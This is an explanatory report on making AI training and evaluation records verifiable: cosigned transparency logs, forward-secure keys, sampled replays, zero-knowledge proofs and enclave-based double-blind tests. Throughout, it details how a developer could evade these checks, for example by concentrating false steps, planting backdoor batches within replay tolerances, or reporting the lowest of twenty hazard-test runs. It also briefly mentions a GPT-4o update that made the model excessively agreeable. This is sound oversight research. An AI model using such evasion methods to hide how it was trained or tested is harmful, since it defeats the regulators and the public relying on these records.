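A dishonest developer might keep two logs, showing its insurer the one with "filter off" and its regulator the one with "filter on", and adding new entries to both. Each reader gets valid inclusion and consistency proofs on every visit. Neither can discover the deception alone, because each log extends the version that reader saw before.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log operator can defeat their specification's auditing methods in this way. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, which is a considerable concession for a system meant to reduce the need for trust.

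Readers can protect themselves by comparing the roots they receive. If the insurer and the regulator do this and ask the developer for a consistency proof between their roots, a developer that has shown them conflicting logs cannot provide one. In Crosby and Wallach's design, everyone who adds an entry immediately passes the resulting signed root to auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible. As with seals on medicine packages, this helps only if the auditors check the roots.

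Outside cosigners make the comparison before readers rely on the log. Each cosigner stores the last root it signed. When the developer submits a new root, it must include a consistency proof from the old one, and the cosigner signs only if the proof is valid. An honest cosigner that has signed a log with the entry "filter off" will refuse to sign a version that changes the entry to "filter on". The specification *tlog cosignature* describes how readers can require signatures from a quorum, or minimum number of cosigners, before they trust an inclusion proof.

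The size of the quorum determines the protection. Suppose there are five cosigners and every reader requires four signatures. Two conflicting logs would need eight signatures, so at least three cosigners would have to sign both. If readers required only two signatures, the developer could show one log to one pair of cosigners and the other log to a different pair, and none of the four would have done anything wrong. Requiring four out of five also lets the log continue when one cosigner is offline. The calculation assumes that the insurer and the regulator rely on the same five organizations, and that the developer doesn't control any of them.

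*NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, already uses cosigning for its logs. Cosigning may suit AI developers better than the original certificate logs do. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains that certificate issuers and log operators are separate parties, whereas in newer transparency logs the same party produces the entries and runs the log. An AI developer that logs its own training also does both, so readers need an outside check more.

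Developers could also help verify one another's logs. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) suggests that machines periodically enter the latest hash from another machine's log into their own. Altering an old entry on one machine would then create a mismatch with the hashes stored on others. If rival AI companies did this, each would have evidence of what its competitors' logs contained at a given time, without being able to read them.

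### Keys that the logging machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey's main concern was an intruder who takes over the machine that writes the log and finds its keys. Their solution, now called forward-secure logging, protects the entries written before the break-in. The machine starts with a secret key, A0, which it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry j, it uses the key Aj to calculate an authentication code that nobody can produce without that key. It then computes the next key,

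A(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", Aj)

and permanently erases Aj. The words in quotation marks are a fixed label that distinguishes this calculation from other uses of the same hash procedure.

An outsider who breaks in after entry 4 and finds A5 would need A2 to change entry 2 convincingly, and getting A2 from A5 would mean running the hash backward. The trusted computer still has A0, so it can derive A2 with two hashes and detect that an altered entry has the wrong code. The outsider could delete entries 2 to 4 but could not write valid replacements, and the trusted computer would detect the deletion when the machine next reported to it.

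The outsider can also compute A6, A7 and every later key. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect what the machine writes after an attacker controls it. Checking also takes longer as the log grows. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that a verifier has to derive all the keys in sequence to reach a given entry. This is a burden for small devices with long logs but trivial for 100 entries.

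The method was intended for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. Schneier and Kelsey note that a machine with a reliable, fast and secure connection could simply send each entry to the trusted computer immediately. AI data centers usually have good connections, and they could send hashes in place of confidential entries. Forward-secure keys are therefore probably most useful to a developer as a second indicator, covering the time between reports to outsiders.

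In the 1998 scheme, the trusted computer that checks the codes could also forge them, because it has the same keys. Holt and Seamons (2005), in *Logcrypt*, used public-key cryptography to separate writing the log from verifying it. Liu and Sharma apply a similar method to training runs. Their software signs each record with a secret key, ski, and uses that key only once. The next pair of keys comes from

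(sk(i+1), vk(i+1)) = KeyGen(H(ski))

where vk is the public key for checking signatures. Each signed record contains the hash of the previous record and the public key for the next one, so a verifier can follow both along the chain.

Erasing old keys does little to restrain a developer that controlled the machine from the start, since the developer could have copied A0 and derived every later key from it. In the faster version of Liu and Sharma's system, a deliberately obscured program on the trainer's own machine handles the keys. They assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program without invalidating the record. This is a strong assumption about a company with skilled engineers and plenty of time, and it differs in kind from assuming that a hash is hard to reverse.

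Forward-secure logging resembles the Time Trap, the anti-evidence seal that erases its key when someone opens the container. Both leave the intruder without a secret needed to make things look untouched. The Time Trap has to detect the opening, so if its light sensor fails, the key remains. A forward-secure log needs no sensor because the machine erases a key after every entry, whether or not anyone has broken in. But an intruder who finds A5 can continue the log with ordinary-looking entries, and a verifier may never learn about the break-in, whereas the Time Trap's display would be stuck at the time of opening. The two methods could work together. Schneier and Kelsey, for example, wanted electronic wallets to log the readings of their tamper sensors, so that the evidence would survive even if the attack succeeded.

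### False entries and missing entries

These logs address later changes, one of the three ways a record can go wrong. Once independent outsiders hold the latest value, neither the employee nor the developer can rewrite entry 2 without creating a mismatch that a verifier can find.

An entry that was false from the start can still have valid timestamps and cosignatures, just as it can have a valid fingerprint. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives a comparable example in which a program fetches a weather report. Cryptographic tools can establish that the report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes a similar point about a system that signs and timestamps AI assessments of grant proposals. An auditor can confirm which model and scoring rules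 produced an assessment and that nobody changed it afterward, but not that the assessment was fair.

The outsiders can detect an entry's deletion if they have already received the latest value, but leaving something out from the start creates no mismatch. Crosby and Wallach extended their Merkle tree so that a log's owner can label entries and prove that a list of all entries with a given label is complete. A verifier could then ask for everything labeled "hazard test" and be sure of receiving every such entry in the log. The proof covers only logged entries, so if the developer ran the test twelve times and logged one result, the verifier would receive only that result.

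Frequent cosigning makes lying in the log less convenient. If the developer has to submit a new root every hour, an employee who notices the missing filter a week later is too late to hide it. Anyone who wants to record a false "filter on" entry has to do so within the hour, before knowing whether a verifier will choose those 1,000 steps for a replay check.

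## Checking that the log matches the training that took place

A log with outside cosigners commits the developer to its claims about each stretch of training. A replay check tests whether those claims were true, for example by repeating steps 41,001 to 42,000 and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer listed filtered batches but trained on unfiltered ones, the replayed weights should differ from the recorded ones.

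Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so verifiers normally repeat a small part that they choose at random. How much they catch depends on how the developer spreads false steps over the run and on how large a difference verifiers must allow between the log and the repeated results.

### Two early methods

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, which works this way. The verifier measures the distance between the replayed weights and the recorded ones as a single number, and accepts the stretch if the number is below a threshold. Other researchers have since published ways to spoof such proofs. According to *OVIG*, the general weakness is that a threshold high enough to allow honest differences can also allow dishonest ones, especially when the replayed stretch is long.

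Proof-of-training-data, which Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud introduced in 2023, checks the model itself for traces of the data. A model temporarily fits the examples from its latest batches unusually well, so the checkpoint from step 42,000 should do better on the batches just before that step than on later ones. If it does, that is evidence that the developer used the declared data, but the developer could also have used other data. In tests by Liu and Sharma, the method did not reliably detect added data.

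### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose the verifier checks each step with probability p, and a check always exposes a false step. One false step escapes with probability 1 − p. If k steps are false, the developer gets away with it only if all of them escape, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| False steps | Caught if the verifier checks 1% of steps | Caught if the verifier checks 10% of steps |
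|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The employee who left the data filter off for 1,000 steps would almost certainly be caught at either rate. The formula does not include the length of the run, so 300 false steps are as easy to catch among a million as among 100,000, although checking 1% of the longer run takes ten times as much work.

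The formula also leaves out how much each false step changes the model. A developer could train a different model elsewhere, swap in its weights at step 60,000 and record the jump as an ordinary step. A verifier who checked 1% of steps would miss the swap 99% of the time. The verifier would have to replay 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching it.

An ordinary step changes the weights only slightly, so a partial remedy is for the verifier to always replay the steps with the largest changes, in addition to the random ones. The developer would then have to spread the swap over many smaller steps, each of which would give the verifier another chance to catch it. Replaying the largest changes helps less against a false step of normal size, such as one batch of examples intended to plant a backdoor.

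Replaying whole stretches creates a similar problem. If the verifier replays 5 of the 100 stretches in the example, it has a 5% chance of catching a single false step. It has the same chance of catching 300 false steps if they are all in one stretch, so a dishonest developer that knows the method would concentrate its cheating.

### Why honest replays differ

The verifier cannot simply compare hashes of the two checkpoints, because rounding often makes an honest replay produce slightly different weights. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

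GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, add up thousands of numbers at once, in an order that can vary from run to run and slightly change the result. Different types of GPU also add and round in different ways. Each step starts from the previous step's weights, so these small differences can build up over a long replay. The verifier therefore has to allow some tolerance for mismatches, and anything a dishonest developer does within that tolerance will pass. With a tighter tolerance, the verifier would reject more honest runs, a tradeoff seal inspectors also face.

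One response is to force the chips to add in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured the resulting slowdown on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs training a language model with 7 billion weights. Training was 1.6% slower with sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 8.2% slower with sequences of 8,192. Very large models create a further difficulty because developers often divide single layers among several chips, which must then exchange data. The fixed-order settings that the researchers tested reduced the bandwidth of this exchange by 64% to 89%.

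Srivastava, Arora and Boneh aimed to make training runs on different GPUs match in *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* (2024). An auditor who doubts a result trains the model again, and both sides store their weights in Merkle trees. They then use binary search to find the first step at which the trees differ, which takes about 17 comparisons for 100,000 steps. This locates the dispute precisely, but the auditor has to repeat the training first.

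Even perfectly controlled software would leave some unexplained differences, because chips occasionally make errors that nobody notices, known as silent data corruption. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of roughly one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of 10 million GPU-hours would contain about 100 to 1,000 errors. A single error looks the same as a deliberate edit. A verifier that rejected every mismatch would therefore reject honest runs, but excusing a few hundred mismatches would let a dishonest developer hide deliberate edits among them.

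### Replays on the developer's own machine

Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma's system, avoids much of the rounding problem by repeating a step on the same machine moments after it happened. A program running beside the training software handles each step as follows:

1. It records fingerprints of the batch, the weights and the optimizer state, which is the extra information that many training methods carry from one step to the next.
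2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It derives a random number from the record so far. On average, this selects one step in 100.
4. If it selects the step, it runs the step again from the saved inputs. It then compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one in a hash chain.

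The verifier checks the signatures and the selection of steps without repeating any training. It also confirms that each step starts from the state where the previous one ended, which prevents the developer from swapping weights between steps, so any swap has to be part of a recorded step. The verifier then checks that the released model matches a checkpoint in the chain. Each batch has a second kind of fingerprint that lets the verifier search the recorded data for a particular passage, such as a question from the hazard test.

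The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick, because the program computes it at every step. Liu and Sharma multiply each table of weights θ by a fixed random matrix Q with few columns:

r = θQ

They call the much smaller result r a sketch and hash it into the record. If Q has 100 columns, a cheat must change at least 101 weights in the same row of the table to leave the sketch unchanged.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, which they trained on two H100 GPUs, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. With 1% of steps replayed, it detected substituted, added and removed training data with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model. The measured detection rates closely matched the theory.

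These results depend on how the attacks were arranged. The researchers spread the false data evenly over the run, so it affected many steps. If a developer put all of it in one batch, the formula would give a 1% chance of detection. These tests don't show whether one batch could do lasting damage.

The mathematical guarantee is also weaker if the developer alters only the weights, in a way that leaves the sketch unchanged. A replay always exposes a false step that leaves the wrong optimizer state, and the formula above applies. But when only the weights are altered and the sketch is unchanged, the replay detects the change only if the one weight it checks at random is among those altered. In a model with 2 billion weights, a random choice would hit one of 101 altered weights about once in 20 million tries. Altering more weights makes detection more likely. Liu and Sharma also tried to design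 harmful changes that would evade the sketch of a 100-million-weight model, and the sketch detected every altered model they report. This is encouraging, but they tested only particular attacks on a small model.

A more serious concern is that the checking program runs on a machine the developer controls. As with the signing keys, Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge the program's behavior. The program shares some of its working environment with the developer's code, and they describe their protection of that environment as "best-effort". They tested the software by asking an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false record that would pass verification, but did not commission a professional security audit. The agent failed after eight hours, which is little evidence of what a company's engineers could do in several months.

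Their formal proofs assume that the program produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. They used a disguised program instead because it is faster, so the version with low overhead does not have the strongest guarantee.

### Replays by a committee

OVIG addresses the case where a company pays an outside provider to adapt a model. A committee repeats parts of the training on its own machines, so the result doesn't depend on a program the provider controls. A majority of the committee must be honest, and the committee has to tolerate differences between chips.

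Setting the tolerance starts with running the declared training on several types of GPU and comparing the gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight changes. OVIG's developers used ten types, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They set separate limits at a series of percentiles, whereas proof-of-learning reduces the differences to a single distance. The typical differences and the largest ones must each stay within their own limit, so a few large differences can't be averaged away. For actual use, the developers tripled all the limits.

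Before the researchers tripled the limits, the check rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps in tests on language and image models. With the tripled limits, it rejected at most 1.1%, which happened when they set the limits using one dataset and applied them to another. They then tried four kinds of cheating: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision and altering the input data. The check caught every instance in the stretches it examined, typically with differences hundreds to millions of times larger than the limits.

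In a harder test, a provider that knew the limits pushed the model toward chosen wrong answers as far as the limits allowed. The attack changed 86 of 100 targeted answers in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, when there was no check, and none under OVIG's limits. Under a single-distance check of the proof-of-learning type, it changed none when the committee could compare every step, 31% when the replayed stretches were 400 steps long, and all of them at 2,000 steps. The OVIG team built this simplified version of proof-of-learning itself, but the pattern fits the known problem with wide thresholds.

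Testing the finished model would not have revealed the manipulation. In a separate experiment with an image classifier, the attack succeeded on all ten chosen targets, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

OVIG's overhead becomes manageable when the stretches between checkpoints are long. The researchers modeled a run of a million steps with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and a committee that replays 5% of the stretches. Verification added 14.3% to the computation, and the provider had to keep 46 GiB of evidence, compared with 91 TiB if it saved every step. However, the provider was training only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights. Saving all 4 billion at the same points would take about 160 times as much space. The committee also sees the training data, which many developers would refuse to disclose.

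At these settings, the committee opens 25 of 500 stretches, so a provider that falsifies one of them escapes 95% of the time. OVIG's answer is a deposit that the provider loses if the committee catches it. For cheating to be unprofitable, the deposit L must satisfy

L > [S + (1 − p)V] / (p − e) − R

where S is the computing cost that cheating saves, V is any other gain from it, p is the chance of detection, e is the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider and R is the fee for the job. In the researchers' example, a deposit of about $493 is enough.

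The deposit would be much larger for an AI developer with a valuable model to release. With p at 5% and e at 0.5%, and leaving aside S and R, it has to be about 21 times V. A developer that stood to gain $100 million from one false stretch would have to deposit about $2.1 billion. Deposits seem better suited to outsourced jobs, where the main temptation is to save on computing.

### Could a proof replace the other checks?

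*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that someone trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the model or the data. If a developer could prove every step this way, the verifier would not need random replays, tolerances or a trusted committee.

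Sound cryptographic proofs challenge the packaging rule's premise that no single indicator is enough, because nobody knows how to forge one with any realistic amount of computing. A mistake in the proving software could still let a false statement through, but the public can inspect that software. Combining several weak indicators would be a poor substitute for one that works.

Researchers have worked toward such proofs for several years. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the trainer uses an unapproved example, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings. The main obstacle is the computing resources these proofs require. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, reviewed the existing systems, including VeriLoRA, which proves single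 steps of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main model fixed. To avoid the computation of proving training steps, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove how well the finished model performs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for the largest training runs.

| Work | What it proves | Scale | Cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step followed the declared calculation | 3 to 13 billion weights, most of them fixed | 122 to 249 seconds per step on one GPU, about 1,000 times the step itself | Any step without its own proof, and how the developer trained the main model |
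| Liang and colleagues | A committed model reaches a stated result on text that an auditor chose afterward | Up to 13 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, 131 seconds for 13 billion | How the developer trained the model, and on what data |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled parts of a run match the committed procedure | A design for 405 billion weights, not yet built | An estimated 2% to 10% of the training cost | Parts that the auditor does not sample, and several common types of training |

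At VeriLoRA's speed, proving every step of a 100,000-step fine-tuning run would take one GPU between 141 and 288 days. The developer could prove many steps in parallel, but the proofs would still take about a thousand times as much computing as the training. Longer inputs require more time and memory. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens of text, proving one step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has.

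Another problem is that existing proof systems work with whole numbers, so they convert the model's weights and calculations into that form. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that the proof then describes a different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. They consider this acceptable for a single answer from a model. In training, however, the proved steps would not lead exactly to the weights the developer obtained, so the verifier would presumably need a tolerance again.

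Developers may also object to disclosing their training procedure. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), this procedure is often a trade secret, and proofs of training do not hide it because the verifier needs it to check the proof.

#### Proving the result instead

The method that Liang and colleagues call a proof of training tests the model's weights and contains no training steps. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and what range of results is acceptable. The developer then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test passages only after this commitment, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer runs the model on these passages and proves that the committed weights give the declared result.

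The work required is the same whether the run had a thousand steps or a million, and the auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. The developer also spends about two to three and a half minutes committing to the weights of one of the smaller models, but can reuse that commitment in later audits. The published proving times are sums of separate measurements on artificial inputs of 512 tokens, so a complete proof might take longer. The proof applies to a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers.

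This would help a verifier who cares about the finished model and doesn't need to know where it came from. It would not expose the employee who left the data filter off, because a model trained on unfiltered data could predict the auditor's passages just as well. It also cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger is absent from those passages.

#### Proving samples of a very large run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to verify the training itself, in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Before the run, the developer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a description of the procedure, which can stay private. During the run, the developer's GPUs compute Merkle roots of the intermediate results at every step, and devices under the auditor's control hash the data traveling between the computers. Later, the auditor chooses parts of the run, and the developer repeats those calculations and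 proves that they match both the Merkle roots and the network traffic.

Without the network devices, a developer could invent a complete set of consistent commitments for training that never happened. The devices cannot observe traffic between GPUs inside the same computer, which remains an open problem.

Within each large calculation, the proof checks a random selection of results. If a fraction f of all the results is wrong and the proof checks k of them, the chance of missing every error is (1 − f)^k. With 4,605 checks, that chance is about 1 in 10^20 when 1% of the results are wrong. The replay formula is the same, and it has the same weakness with rare errors. If only one result in a million is wrong, 4,605 checks have less than a 0.5% chance of finding an error.

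The auditor samples steps too. Proving one full step of a 405-billion-weight model would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost around $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, while the training run itself costs $100 million. The researchers instead suggest 10 full-step proofs and 10,600 smaller ones, for about $326,000. Even if every proof covered a different step, the auditor would leave 89% of the steps unexamined. A single false step would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving a full proof.

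For some claims, a few checks are enough. If a developer secretly trains on twice as much data as it declared, about half the steps use data missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks give the auditor a 99% chance of finding at least one of those steps. If the developer trains on 10% more, the auditor needs 49 checks for the same chance. The design can also keep a running total of the computing used and make a proof fail if the total passes a limit set before training.

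Much of this is still a plan. The slowdown from fixing the order of addition was measured on a much smaller model, and most of the other overheads are estimates. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. They say the riskiest milestone is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change each weight. Nobody had demonstrated one for a full language model in the GPUs' own arithmetic, and failure would mean redesigning the protocol. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training runs across several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. All three are important in current frontier AI.

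The proposal also relies on a combination of indicators. Its designers describe the network devices, the Merkle roots and the random sampling as three layers of defense, each necessary because the others have gaps. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes a similar position, though its tentative first choice is to repeat calculations in an isolated facility, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature. Both options use random samples from records that the developer has already committed to. At the largest scale, then, current proofs would strengthen one layer of the packaging rule without replacing the others.

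More efficient proofs could change that, but even a proof of every step would cover only the declared run and its committed inputs. It would not reveal a second, unlogged run, or show that the people who labeled the data did so honestly. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) also shows that no zero-knowledge method can cover every calculation that depends on outside sources, such as human opinions or physical experiments. This problem disappears if the source signs each answer. A developer that trains a model on human ratings could therefore ask the raters to sign them. The proof would then establish that the developer used those ratings, though a careless or bribed rater could also provide a valid signature.

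## Records of evaluation results

Verifying a training run establishes where a model came from. In the example, however, the release depends on the model's score on a hazard test, so that score needs its own record.

### What belongs with a score

A developer can commit to the details of a test by hashing them together into one log entry. The table lists each part the entry should cover and how a true score could mislead if that part were left out.

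| Part of the record | How a true score could mislead without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model | The developer tested an earlier checkpoint than the one it released |
| Test items | The developer left out the 50 hardest questions |
| Instructions and tools | The model could not search the web during the test, but customers' copies can |
| Sampling settings | The model gave its most likely answer in the test, but gives customers more varied ones |
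| Raw answers | Nobody can check how the grader treated borderline cases |
| Grading method | A lenient grader counted vague instructions for making a weapon as harmless |
| Time | The test took place before an update that changed the model's behavior |

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) mentions further questions raised by tests of AI agents, namely how the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps) is designed and how the sandbox (the closed environment where the test takes place) is configured.

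Small choices in grading can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the hazard test has 260 questions and the model gives hazardous answers to 161 of them, a score of 61.9%. The grader then excludes 13 of the hazardous answers as too garbled to judge. That leaves 148 out of 247, or 59.9%, just under the 60% limit. Each exclusion might be defensible, but a verifier needs the raw answers and the exclusion rule to judge that.

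Published records can be much looser than this. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* identifies the model by the name customers use to request it. Google used "default sampling settings" unless otherwise indicated, and averaged "multiple trials" for smaller benchmarks. A verifier would need the number of trials and the actual settings, since defaults can change. The scores in Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) are for a model with "preview" in its name, and a verifier couldn't tell from the name alone whether a later version has the same weights.

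### One name, many configurations

When a customer sends a request to a named model, the provider decides which weights, hidden instructions, safety filters and machines will handle it, and can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days, keeping the same name throughout. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

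Ristea and Mavroudis define the missing property, which they call referential stability. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that someone reaches with the name i on occasion c. The name is stable over a context C, such as a period, a country or a group of users, if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A safety claim about an unstable name may be true of the system somebody tested, but later readers cannot reliably find out which system that was.

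They then tested whether OpenAI's own labels could solve the problem. OpenAI returns some responses with a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced them. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, the researchers repeatedly sent the same prompt to six model names, using the same account, location and settings. They collected 11,600 codes for each name, or 69,600 in total.

The undated name GPT-4.1 returned 223 different codes. Dated names also returned many codes, although researchers often treat them as fixed versions. One dated version of GPT-4.1 returned 163, and the steadiest name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's responses, so two random responses from the same name would have matching codes less than a fifth of the time.

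These measurements show that a verifier cannot use the code to confirm that today's model is the one that took last month's test. They do not show that the weights changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on, and a different type of chip or a software update might be enough to produce a new one. The researchers counted codes and did not measure whether the model had become more or less safe. OpenAI has marked the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

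An outsider can instead ask the model a fixed set of questions, store the pattern of its answers and repeat the questions later. Ristea and Mavroudis cite LLMmap, a tool that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. However, a method that can tell models apart may not detect a small change to one of them. A provider that recognizes the questions could also tune a new version to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend this method for detecting accidental changes, and hardware attestation when the provider might want to hide a change.

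### Testing a model inside an enclave

Researchers have tried running evaluations in trusted execution environments, also called enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025) adds a public registry for the attested results. Its prototype cost 2.2 times as much as running the same tests on ordinary CPUs and 21.7 times as much as running them on GPUs. The second figure is probably so high because the prototype used Amazon's enclaves, which run on CPUs.

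In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe a trial on a GPU that they believe was the first to protect one organization's commercial model and another's private test at the same time. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and kept its weights secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit auditor, kept the test questions and the model's answers secret from Google. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that previously either the evaluator had to risk revealing its questions or the developer had to risk handing over its weights.

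The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for analyzing the answers.
2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud provider. This gives it no special powers except the ability to switch the enclave off.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software and check it.
4. If their programs have to work closely together, they exchange dummy versions for testing.
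5. Each uploads its secret files and its code, hiding the parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each reviews the other's code. A program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they agreed on.

The signature in step 3 is made with a private key that the chip derives from secret numbers the manufacturer built into it. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and the signed report contains all these hashes. A party can compare them with the hashes of the software it expects. The party also supplies a random number that the report must include, so that nobody can present an old report as new.

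The questions, which no model had ever processed, came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test run by the benchmark organization MLCommons. They covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

Neither evaluation produced a public safety score. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale measurements. The published result is that the procedure works when both sides have something real to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that an earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, used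 only public material. That trial tested GPT-2, a small, old model, on five rows of a biology dataset.

People still did much of the work in 2026. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, and lawyers and engineers on both sides had to agree on contracts and review code. Trask and colleagues consider this coordination a bigger obstacle than the extra computing, which they estimate at less than 5% based on Nvidia's measurements.

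AVERI also had to take some things on trust. Google found it too difficult to run the model using only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud provider was also the model's developer. The trial is therefore better evidence that an enclave can keep test questions confidential than that it can stop a dishonest developer from faking a result.

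### Signing the score

The hardware in the Google trial signed a description of the software. It could not vouch for a score, because AVERI's staff did the grading themselves. If a program inside the enclave did the grading, the enclave could sign the whole result. Bicakci's system for grant assessments includes such a record, which joins hashes of the proposal, the model's full input and its output to a measurement of the model, the scoring rules and the prompt. For the hazard test, the equivalent would be something like

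B = Sign(H(model), H(questions), H(settings), H(answers), H(grading rules), score, time)

In Bicakci's design, the enclave creates a new signing key for each session, and the attestation report certifies that key. A valid signature therefore links the result to one session and its software. An employee could not later attach the score to a different checkpoint without invalidating the signature.

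In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined major cloud vendors' documentation as of May 22, 2026. Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Google all had tools for testing models and reporting the results, but none of them signed the results cryptographically. OpenAI was due to shut down its tool on November 30.

Ansari lists signed evaluation results among technologies that need roughly five to ten years of research. That may be too pessimistic for the enclave version. Ansari also found that Anthropic and Google already sign records of a model's intermediate reasoning so that they can recognize the records when customers send them back. The Google trial, which came after Ansari's documentation, ran a commercial model in an enclave. A signed, machine-graded score would mostly combine these existing parts.

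An attested evaluation result would apply only to the weights inside the enclave. To confirm that customers receive the same model, a verifier would also need the machines that serve customers to attest to the same hash of the weights. Ansari found no vendor that offered attested answers through its ordinary interface.

### The lowest of twenty runs

Even a signed score for the right model can be misleading. Suppose a model's true score on the hazard test, meaning its average over a very large number of runs, is 62%, so it should fail. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its score varies from run to run, here with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of them will be below 60%.

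The developer runs the test 20 times and reports the lowest score. For a normal distribution, the lowest of 20 results is on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected report is

62 − 1.87 × 3 ≈ 56.4%

| Number of runs | Expected lowest score | Chance that at least one is under 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 25% |
| 5 | 58.5% | 77% |
| 10 | 57.4% | 95% |
| 20 | 56.4% | 99.7% |

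Every signature on the reported run is valid. The enclave ran the declared model on the declared questions, and nobody altered the answers. The developer deceives by leaving out the other 19 runs. If it had to report the average of all 20, that average would typically be within a point of 62% and would fall below 60% only about once in 700 attempts.

Stating a margin of error would not fix this. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards agency, lists inaccurate uncertainty estimates among the common faults in benchmark reporting. But even if the developer correctly stated that single runs vary by about 6 points in either direction, 56.4% would still look like a typical result rather than the best of 20.

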